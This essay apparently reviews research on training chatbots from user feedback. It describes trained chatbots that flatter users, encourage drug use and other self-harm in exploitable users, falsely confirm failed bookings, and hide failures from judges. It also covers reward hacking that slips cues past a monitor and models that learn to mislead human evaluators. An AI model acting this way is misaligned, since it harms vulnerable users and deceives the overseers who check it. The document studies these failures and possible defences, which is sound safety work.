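In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. In another, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. When a couple wanted a table for their anniversary, the chatbot cheerfully confirmed a reservation that didn't exist. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter. It answered a question about political violence by praising Stalin.

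The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score conversations for harm or deception, and counted those that scored above the midpoint of the scale as problematic. For risky actions, they counted how often the simulated user went ahead with them. Before training, the chatbot rarely behaved badly, apart from some of its advice on risky actions and a tendency to agree with people about politics. After training, problematic conversations were far more common in all four settings, and reached 100% in the most harmful therapy topics.

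Some learned behaviors also carried over to new situations. For example, a chatbot trained only on risky actions consistently lied about bookings.

### How little planning it took

The simulated therapy-talk and political-question conversations ended after a single reply. The chatbot's reward was the user's reaction to that reply, so it could not gain anything by influencing later turns. It still learned to be extremely sycophantic and to encourage self-destructive behaviour.

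The other two settings lasted two exchanges, and the reward was the average rating of both replies, which makes them short cases of multi-turn optimization. The second exchange mattered little for the booking lie, since the user was pleased at once, but it was essential for risky actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious reply gets a 6, the user decides against the risk, and the next reply also gets a 6, for an average of 6. An encouraging reply gets a 6 too, but the user takes the risk, enjoys it and gives the next reply a 9, for an average of 7.5. Including one more exchange in the reward was therefore enough to reward the chatbot for changing what the user did outside the conversation.

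Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges and found no significant increase in harm over one or two. This is weak evidence that longer conversations add no danger, because training became unstable. They blame the instability on their training method and expect longer conversations to make manipulation more effective as methods improve.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

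In the first therapy experiments, every user wanted support for a harmful urge. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since many people with an addiction would rather hear a hard truth. They added users who had the same kinds of problems but gave low ratings to encouragement of the urge and high ratings to good advice. They called users who could be induced to reward harmful replies "gameable".

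The chatbot could see notes about each user, like those some chat products save from earlier conversations. The notes described exploitable users as dependent on the chatbot or inclined to treat its words as absolute truth, and the other users as independent or open to feedback.

Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers demonstrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions had the same history and sent the same message, and only their character traits differed. The chatbot offered to help the Mateo who was open to feedback find the causes of his anger. It told the Mateo who believed its advice was infallible to yell more often so that people would respect him.

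The chatbot treated exploitable users about equally badly whatever their share of the population. Their share matters less than one might expect because the chatbot can give different replies to different people. Let p be the probability that a user is exploitable, given everything the chatbot can see. Let G be the rise in rating from encouraging an exploitable user, and L the fall from encouraging anyone else. Encouragement raises the average rating if

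$$p\,G>(1-p)\,L$$

If G and L are equal, encouragement raises the expected reward only when p exceeds one half. Without any cue, p is 2%, so training favours not encouraging. But suppose a phrase appears in the notes of 90% of exploitable users and 1% of the others. For users with that phrase, p is about 65%, so training favours encouraging all of them, including the roughly one third who don't want it.

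The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that whether a model learns to manipulate exploitable users depends on the number of conversations with them, not their share of the total. A language model can talk about Paris, for instance, even though Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. The argument holds if the cues that identify exploitable users are clear. If 2% of a product's 100 million users were exploitable, that would be two million people.

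### What the chatbot used as a cue

A chatbot might target users whose notes call them gullible because it understands what the word means. For the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) followed up reviewers' suggestions and tried other cues:

| Difference between exploitable users and others | What happened |
|---|---|
| The notes suggest a favourite colour: red for exploitable users, blue for the rest | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |
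| No notes, but fairly clear differences in the first message | Also faster |
| No notes, and subtle differences in the first message | The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but did better after two |
| No notes, and identical first messages | The chatbot used the second message, with many mistakes: 75% of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, and 20% of the others |

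The colour test is the most informative because wearing a lucky red armband is unrelated to being easily led. The chatbot was therefore learning only which users rewarded encouragement. The researchers suspect that notes about gullibility slowed the learning because a safety-trained model is more careful with users described as vulnerable.

In all of these tests, half of the users were exploitable, which makes weak cues much more useful than they would be if such users were rare. If G and L are equal and half of users are exploitable, encouragement raises the expected reward when a cue is even slightly more common among exploitable users than among the others. If 2% are exploitable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common. So the tests don't show that a chatbot could pick out a 2% minority from subtle differences in how people write. Saved notes or long conversations might provide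 strong enough cues.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here ordinary training on feedback produced one. The researchers add that users could in principle train a chatbot, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people who share their profile.

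### Safety data and a judge

The researchers tried to prevent the harm while keeping the benefits of user feedback. They first added training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, two public datasets of human judgments about safe and harmful replies. This reduced harm slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.

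The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this judge. One received a general question about harm, another received a long list of principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth version relabeled rejected conversations as thumbs-down. The judge often reduced harm, but no version eliminated it and none was clearly the best.

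With the judge, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of them. When one user wanted a pass for a film festival and the booking tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention the failure. It warned that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user will eventually discover a false confirmation, but may never learn about the failed booking after giving up on the festival. Carroll, in his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares the process to "whack a mole". The incentive remains after each fix, so the manipulation comes back in a subtler form.

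The blog post gives two reasons for the judge's failure. With bookings and risky actions, the judge often didn't recognize subtle manipulation as harmful. For bookings, this happened even though the researchers let it see the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors counted as deception. A better judge than GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in 2024, might fix this.

A more accurate judge wouldn't fix the other problem. In therapy talk and political questions, the chatbot became harmful even though the judge caught most of the harmful conversations. By the end, the judge was rejecting nearly all the therapy conversations. The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from the mild cases the judge let through. If the thumbs-ups in one round have an average harm score of 1.9 and the thumbs-downs 1.2, for example, training pushes the chatbot towards more indulgent replies. Nothing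 stops it at 2, because a reply that scores 4 is removed from the data without a penalty.

Cursor had a similar gap when it discarded broken tool calls, and closed it by scoring them as failures. The fourth version of the judge made the equivalent fix. It worked somewhat better than simple removal, but harmful behaviour survived, perhaps because the judge can only penalize what it detects.

A judge might be more useful for checking replies before users see them. It recognized most of the harmful replies in therapy conversations and to political questions and could have blocked those, but it would have missed many of the others. After the talk, someone asked whether a model could identify exploitable users so that developers could exclude them from the training data. Carroll thought the idea might have merit but hadn't worked it out.

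### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues evaluated the trained chatbots with two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much a user's attitude to a poem, argument or maths solution changes the chatbot's comments on it. The toxicity score is the share of unfinished sentences that the chatbot completed with toxic text at least once in 25 tries. Lower scores are better.

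| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

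The chatbot that lied about bookings got the same scores on these tests as the original. The one that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than before. Safety data improved the scores most, but the therapy chatbot still encouraged harm, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

The tests missed the change because their prompts contain no failed bookings and no notes about a dependent patient. A reader of the blog post asked about testing the chatbots with such notes, and one of the researchers guessed that the chatbots would look much more sycophantic and toxic. Only the developer is well placed to run such a test, because outsiders don't know which cues appeared in the training data.

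Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. The researchers took a chatbot trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were exploitable and had it write out its reasoning before each reply. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. One of 20 replies advised him not to take it. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The chatbot had not written out its reasoning during training, so it wasn't directly rewarded for these excuses.

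The chatbot's reasoning is hard to interpret because the prompt told it to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal, and because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Still, a developer who searched the reasoning for malicious intent would have found mostly expressions of concern.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

The researchers wrote the users' preferences into the prompts. For exploitable overspenders, for example, they told the rating model that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do.

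Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users who reward manipulation is enough for a model to learn it, and that such a minority probably exists. People like to hear that they are right, they give feedback before they see the consequences, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. Some also want harmful replies. The correlation between thumbs-ups and potentially disempowering conversations on Claude.ai also suggests that such users exist.

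I find the general reply convincing, but the 2% result depends on unusually tidy users.

The simulated exploitable users rewarded encouragement every time, and their notes clearly distinguished them from other users. Real people are less consistent, which would reduce G in the formula above and slow the learning. Their notes would also be a less reliable guide to who is exploitable.

Some settings also made harmful behaviour unusually rewarding. The booking tool always failed, and people who took risks always enjoyed them. The booking chatbot was told that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. However, it was allowed to give ticket details only after a successful tool call, so it had to break a rule to lie. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge,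 and that measuring how often it does would take experiments in real use.

The researchers used Llama for both the chatbot and most of the simulated users, so the chatbot might have learned to exploit quirks of its own model family. This is less likely because problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the researchers had spent less effort on tuning their training.

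Even a model with 27 billion parameters is small compared with the leading assistants of 2026. A larger model may retain its safety training better, but it may also be better at identifying exploitable users. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation worse, because their method found harmful replies only by random sampling.

They also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on apps known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai. This is a reason to investigate whether that optimization contributed, but it isn't evidence that it did, because companion apps also attract lonely people and encourage role-play.

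The researchers didn't test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. A company with a large chat product could get much of the missing evidence from its existing logs. It could compare the number of thumbs-ups on conversations in which the chatbot encouraged something harmful with the number on similar conversations in which it gave careful advice. Doing this separately for users whose saved notes suggest dependence would give a rough estimate of how many people reward harmful replies and how easily a model could identify them.

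## Is a next-message reward as safe as annotators' ratings of single replies?

In the experiments with simulated users, chatbots learned to manipulate them within a single exchange. Annotators outside the conversation would probably have marked many of those replies down. But annotators make mistakes too, and bandit RLHF, like next-message rewards, scores one reply at a time and ignores whatever happens later.

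There is a stronger case that a next-message reward is riskier than annotators' ratings of single replies, because the score depends on the person whom the reply can flatter or deceive. Another view is that the two are about equally safe, since neither rewards a chatbot for influencing a user over a long period. The size of the risk depends on which reactions developers score, what else they check, and how they retrain and choose new versions.

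### The case for looking one message ahead

Suppose a chatbot could make someone dependent on it by casting doubt on their friends for ten turns, and the person would be upset during those turns but delighted with the chatbot afterwards. Under multi-turn optimization, the later pleased messages can outweigh the ten upset ones. With a next-message reward, each of the ten replies scores badly and gets no credit for the later messages, so training makes those replies less likely.

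Researchers call this kind of training *myopic*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes it as a safeguard for future AI systems whose plans people can't follow. The trainer rewards each step on its own, using an overseer's judgment of whether the step looks useful for what comes next.

In one of their experiments, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the first step credit for success at the second, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its programs passed them but did badly on a better, held-out set of tests. When the rewards were the same but the first step got no credit for the second, the model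 earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through tone. It described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The myopic model made its decisions without using nationality.

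Farquhar and colleagues call these tricks *multi-step reward hacking*, meaning that they take at least two steps to work. The tasks were short and designed to encourage cheating, so they show that myopic training can remove the incentive to cheat, but not how often that incentive would matter in ordinary chat.

A next-message reward removes much the same incentive. This is an advantage over multi-turn optimization but not over bandit RLHF, which is also myopic. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward without a second step.

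*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives two toy examples that show which kinds of influence a short horizon removes. In one, a recommender system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy story, which scores −100, and loves each later one, which scores 100, so only a system that looks at least three steps ahead gains by converting him. In the other, clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead always shows it, and one that looks further ahead doesn't.

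Flattery is more like clickbait than like Bob's conversion, because the user sends a pleased message right away and any regret comes too late to affect the reward.

### How a reply reaches its reward

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, developed a way to work out an agent's incentives from a diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's action, its reward and everything in between, with arrows showing what affects what. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) write in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action to that thing and from there to its reward.

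"Incentive" here just means that actions with a certain effect score higher, so training makes them more common. The agent needn't plan anything. For chatbots, the paths are:

| Training | Path from reply to reward | What a reply can gain from changing |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit RLHF | Reply → annotator's opinion → score | The annotator's opinion |
| Next-message reward | Reply → user's beliefs and mood → next message → score | The user's beliefs and mood right after reading |
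| Multi-turn optimization | Reply → user's beliefs and mood → all later messages → scores | The user's beliefs, mood and habits for the rest of the conversation |

Bandit RLHF also bases its reward on a person's reaction, but that person is an annotator, whereas a next-message reward directly favors replies that influence the thinking of the user the chatbot is supposed to help. An annotator who believes a confident falsehood gives it a high score and moves on to the next item, but a user who believes it may buy the wrong television or stop taking a medicine.

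A next-message reward also falls short of MONA here, even though it is myopic. Farquhar and colleagues require that the overseer's approval not depend on the action's actual effects, and the user's next message is an effect of the reply. They tested breaking this rule in the loan task by giving each rewritten application to a second model with frozen weights and scoring it on whether that model made the right decision. The rewriting model again learned to cheat by conveying nationality through the sentiment of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on it.

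### Cutting the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a way to keep a reward while removing the incentive to influence certain parts of the world. They call a part *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The trainer calculates the reward the action would have earned if the delicate part were in the state that some default action would have led to.

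Applied to a next-message reward, let z(y) be the user's state of mind after reply y, and let ȳ be a neutral default reply. If the user's message o depends on both the reply and the state of mind, the objective changes from the first line to the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(o(y,\,z(y)))\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(o(y,\,z(\bar y)))\big]$$

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan, and the chance of a thank-you is 0.2 after a neutral reply. Useful advice raises that chance by 0.3, and making the user feel brilliant raises it by 0.4. The ordinary reward is higher for flattery (0.6) than for advice (0.5). The path-specific reward is calculated as if the user's self-regard hadn't changed, so flattery scores 0.2 and advice still scores 0.5.

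The researchers' demonstration is a small grid in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, unless the person ends up in the river for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one.

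A chatbot's reply affects the user's next message almost entirely through the user's mind. If developers treated the whole mind as delicate, meaning that the model should not be rewarded for influencing it, no useful signal would remain. They would instead have to separate what the user learned from what the user was made to feel, then guess what the user would have written in a state of mind that never occurred. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments can identify such effects only one step ahead, which is a point in favour of next-message rewards over longer horizons. But even one step would require some measurement of users' beliefs and moods.

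Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee safety either. In a simulated news recommender, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. A chatbot that learned flattery from human writing could likewise flatter people whatever its reward is.

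### Why a reward model doesn't remove the user

When developers train against a reward model fitted to logged reactions, the scores are estimates of how a user would have reacted, even though no user reads the replies written in training and the process looks exactly like bandit RLHF. If logged users thanked the chatbot for confirming bookings that had in fact failed, an accurate reward model will give false confirmations high scores, and training against it will produce the same kind of reply as training on live users would. The frozen model in the loan task played a similar role. It couldn't learn or respond to the training, but the rewriting model still learned how to sway it.

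Farquhar, Carey and Everitt discuss a similar-sounding idea that does help. Developers could learn a model of what a person prefers, freeze it, and use it to judge everything the system does later. That model captures what the person wanted before reading the reply, while a model of reactions captures what people do after reading it. The case that matters here is when the reply changes the reader's mind, because only then do the two models give different answers.

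### Annotators can be flattered and misled too

A reward model trained on annotators' ratings can also favour replies that fool the people judging them, so the comparison depends partly on how easily annotators are fooled. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each reply was. They found that agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply annotators chose. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful replies.

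Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 misconceptions, some agreeing with the user and some correcting them. To make the agreeing replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers who did not hold the misconception and couldn't look anything up usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, did worse, preferring the agreeing reply to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

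Annotators can also be misled about facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the output was correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. RLHF raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the output was hardly more often correct. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

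The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model had learned to write harder-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tend to try. Every reply in this study was scored on its own, with no user and no conversation, so bandit RLHF is enough to teach a model to mislead people. The reward for programs depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests. A developer might consider this a careless stand-in for human judgment, but it matched the judges' decisions nearly as well as the judges matched each other.

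None of these studies compares outsiders with users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, come closest, using three public datasets in which people chose between replies. A language model graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The numbers below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

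| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Wrong moral claims | Low-stakes claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website, about their own requests | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of differing values | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

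Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found much of it where agreement was appropriate. But the results for wrong moral claims and high stakes are worrying for user feedback. People judging answers to their own questions favoured agreement most when their moral claim was wrong, and more when the stakes were high than when they were low. Crowdworkers acting as users favoured agreement more when the stakes were low.

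The datasets also differ in their topics, chatbots and instructions, so the gap may not come from whose question it was. Arena votes are explicit feedback too, and a user's next message might favor agreement more or less than their vote does. Still, the table is consistent with the idea that people judge an argument more impartially when they have no stake in it.

Replacing annotators with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained one version of a small Llama model with judges told to emphasize these values and another with judges told to play them down. After 1,000 steps, the first version agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at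 random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Users' one advantage over annotators is that they try things out, as Cursor's customers do with its code. A next-message reward is therefore probably safer than annotators' ratings for mistakes that users notice quickly, but probably less safe for replies that please the user and turn out badly later.

### Three replies and three rewards

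An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of reward changes what a chatbot learns. A user is excited about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks what the chatbot thinks. It could reply in three ways:

- **Reply A** is accurate and unwelcome. It says that the friend's figures don't add up and explains why.
- **Reply B** is flattering. It says the user has a good eye for business and should go ahead.
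- **Reply C** withholds the answer. It says that one thing will decide whether the investment is wise, and that it will explain after a few questions.

Annotators score the three replies from 0 to 1. The next columns give the chance that each of the user's next three messages is positive, and the sum uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reply | Annotators' score | First message | Second message | Third message | Discounted sum |
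|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accurate) | **0.80** | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| B (flattering) | 0.40 | **0.75** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| C (withholding) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | **1.70** |

Bandit RLHF favours A, the next-message reward favours B and multi-turn optimization favours C. A annoys the user at first, but they change their mind after checking the figures. B delights the user until they check the figures. C keeps the user curious, and they are pleased when they finally get the answer.

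A longer horizon does correct the next-message reward's error about flattery, because B's sum drops below A's once the discount exceeds about 0.58. But C scores higher than A at every discount. B scores highest below about 0.39 and C scores highest above it, so no choice of horizon makes the chatbot give the accurate answer straight away. In this example, the problem is that the reward scores the user's pleasure, and changing the horizon only changes which bad reply scores highest.

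The numbers are chosen to make the three rewards disagree. For many requests, such as a question about the boiling point of water, all three would favour the same reply. The annotators' 0.8 for A is also generous given the evidence above, since hurried annotators might have scored B highest if it had included a few invented statistics about restaurants.

### What retraining can bring back

A next-message reward doesn't count effects beyond the next message, but a company that keeps releasing new versions may take them into account. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that change their own future inputs, which they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away readers who are hard to predict, instead of by predicting clicks better. A learner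 with a short horizon normally isn't rewarded for the benefits of such a change.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the benefits stay hidden, using a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next. An agent trained only on the current round should defect, and with simple training methods it did. They then added *population-based training*, in which many agents learn side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth. With this change, many agents learned to cooperate. Each agent still trained on one round at a time, but selection between agents depended on scores that earlier cooperation had raised.

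Chatbot companies do something similar when they train several versions, release each to a group of users for some weeks and keep the one with the best metrics. Chai's developers chose between reward models this way, using conversation length and retention. In the restaurant example, suppose that training with slightly different settings produces a separate version favouring each of the replies. A company that keeps the version with the most pleased messages per user over a month will probably keep the one that favours C, even though no version was trained on more than one message. Bandit RLHF does not prevent this, because the long horizon comes from choosing between versions.

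The effect doesn't need a competition between versions. When a company retrains on fresh logs, its earlier versions have helped decide who is still there to be logged. Suppose a chatbot has 800 users who prefer accuracy and 200 who prefer flattery:

| Users | Chance of a pleased message after an accurate reply | Chance after a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Prefer flattery | 0.30 | 0.80 |
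| Average, 800 and 200 users | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Average, 400 and 200 users | 0.50 | 0.60 |

At first, flattery is ahead by 2 points, so the chatbot becomes a little more flattering. If half of the first group then gets tired of the flattery and leaves, its lead grows to 10 points in the next round of data. No user has changed their mind, and training never rewarded the chatbot for losing anyone.

Using the product may also change users' views. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a reward model on new feedback may not undo harmful influence, because people who have been influenced will ask for more of the same. For example, a user who has come to believe in conspiracies will give ratings that favour conspiracy stories. Annotators who never use the product aren't driven away by its flattery, and talking to it doesn't change their views, though the prompts they rate may still come from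 its remaining users.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. This worked in the game but not in their simulated news recommender. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the recommender experiment, swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but increased it in the end, apparently because it also made the recommendations more accurate. A chatbot company could approximate this by testing each version only on new users. A version would then not inherit its predecessors' effects on users, but it could still benefit from its own effects during the test.

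### Waiting to see how things turn out

If the problem with a next-message reward is that users react too early, developers could ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared early and late ratings of a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the simulated customer couldn't. The customer asked questions, chose a product or none, and rated the service. The researchers also scored the customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, a product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price.

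When customers rated the service right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but lowered their real benefit until it was negative. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did. When customers instead rated the service after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, training raised both satisfaction and real benefit, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

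Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes are safe even when they are inaccurate. The language model that generates them needn't see what the assistant said, so the assistant can't gain by distorting the model's predictions. A person's own expectations, by contrast, come directly from the assistant's persuasive claims. All the training feedback came from a language model, though a later study with real people also favoured the assistant trained on hindsight.

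Farquhar and colleagues object that rating in hindsight fixes a one-step problem by creating a multi-step one. Rating by outcomes rewards whatever led to them, including routes that people don't understand, as in the loan task with the frozen model. They prefer ratings based on foresight and better methods for spotting bad single replies. They are mainly concerned with future systems and don't recommend MONA for current ones. For today's chatbots, whose best-documented failures occur within one or two replies, the results with the shopping assistant are more persuasive than the objection.

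Hindsight is a good check on claims about televisions, but it works poorly when the reply has changed what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, and she ends up happily eating fast food. If asked a year later, she would give it full marks. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when its users' preferences can change. Each one either left room for undesirable influence or could make the system so cautious that it did nothing.

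Late ratings are also hard to combine with retraining as fast as Cursor's.

### Keeping a judge outside the conversation

Developers can combine users' reactions with the judgment of someone outside the conversation. In the restaurant example, suppose the reward is a weighted average of the annotators' score and the chance that the next message is positive. The accurate reply gets the higher reward only if the annotators' score has more than half the weight. At exactly half, A and B both get 0.575.

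A threshold works better than an average here. If the user's reaction counts only when annotators score the reply 0.7 or more, a delighted user can't make up for a bad reply. B and C then get no reward, but the reaction can still help choose between two accurate replies, one blunt and one tactful. Meta's researchers suggested a similar rule for hearts but hadn't tried it.

The threshold depends on annotators recognizing a bad reply. Williams and colleagues found that an automated judge missed subtle manipulation, and they expect that any source of feedback can be gamed to some degree. But developers can improve annotation by hiring experts, giving annotators more time and tools, combining several people's opinions, and choosing a wider range of people, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend based on the Community Alignment results. Developers have no comparable way to make millions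 of users less susceptible to flattery.

### Limiting how far each round can go

Developers can also limit how strongly they train on any reward. If they take the MIT group's penalty for drifting from a reference model and apply it to whole replies, training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/c), where r is the reply's reward and c is the weight of the penalty. A larger c therefore means weaker training.

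Suppose the original chatbot gives reply A 80% of the time, B 5% and C 15%. One round of training on the next-message reward with c = 0.5 raises B to about 10% and lowers A to about 70%, which may be tolerable. If the developer then uses the new version as the reference for the next round, the changes compound. After five rounds with the same rewards, B reaches 59% and A falls to 17%, the same result as one round of training five times as strong.

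If the developer keeps measuring the penalty from the original chatbot, B stays at about 10% however many rounds follow. But this also limits improvements that users are right to reward, so a company that retrains for months will eventually want a newer reference model. It is sensible to switch after people outside the conversations have checked the new version's replies, because any flattery it has picked up becomes the starting point for the next round.
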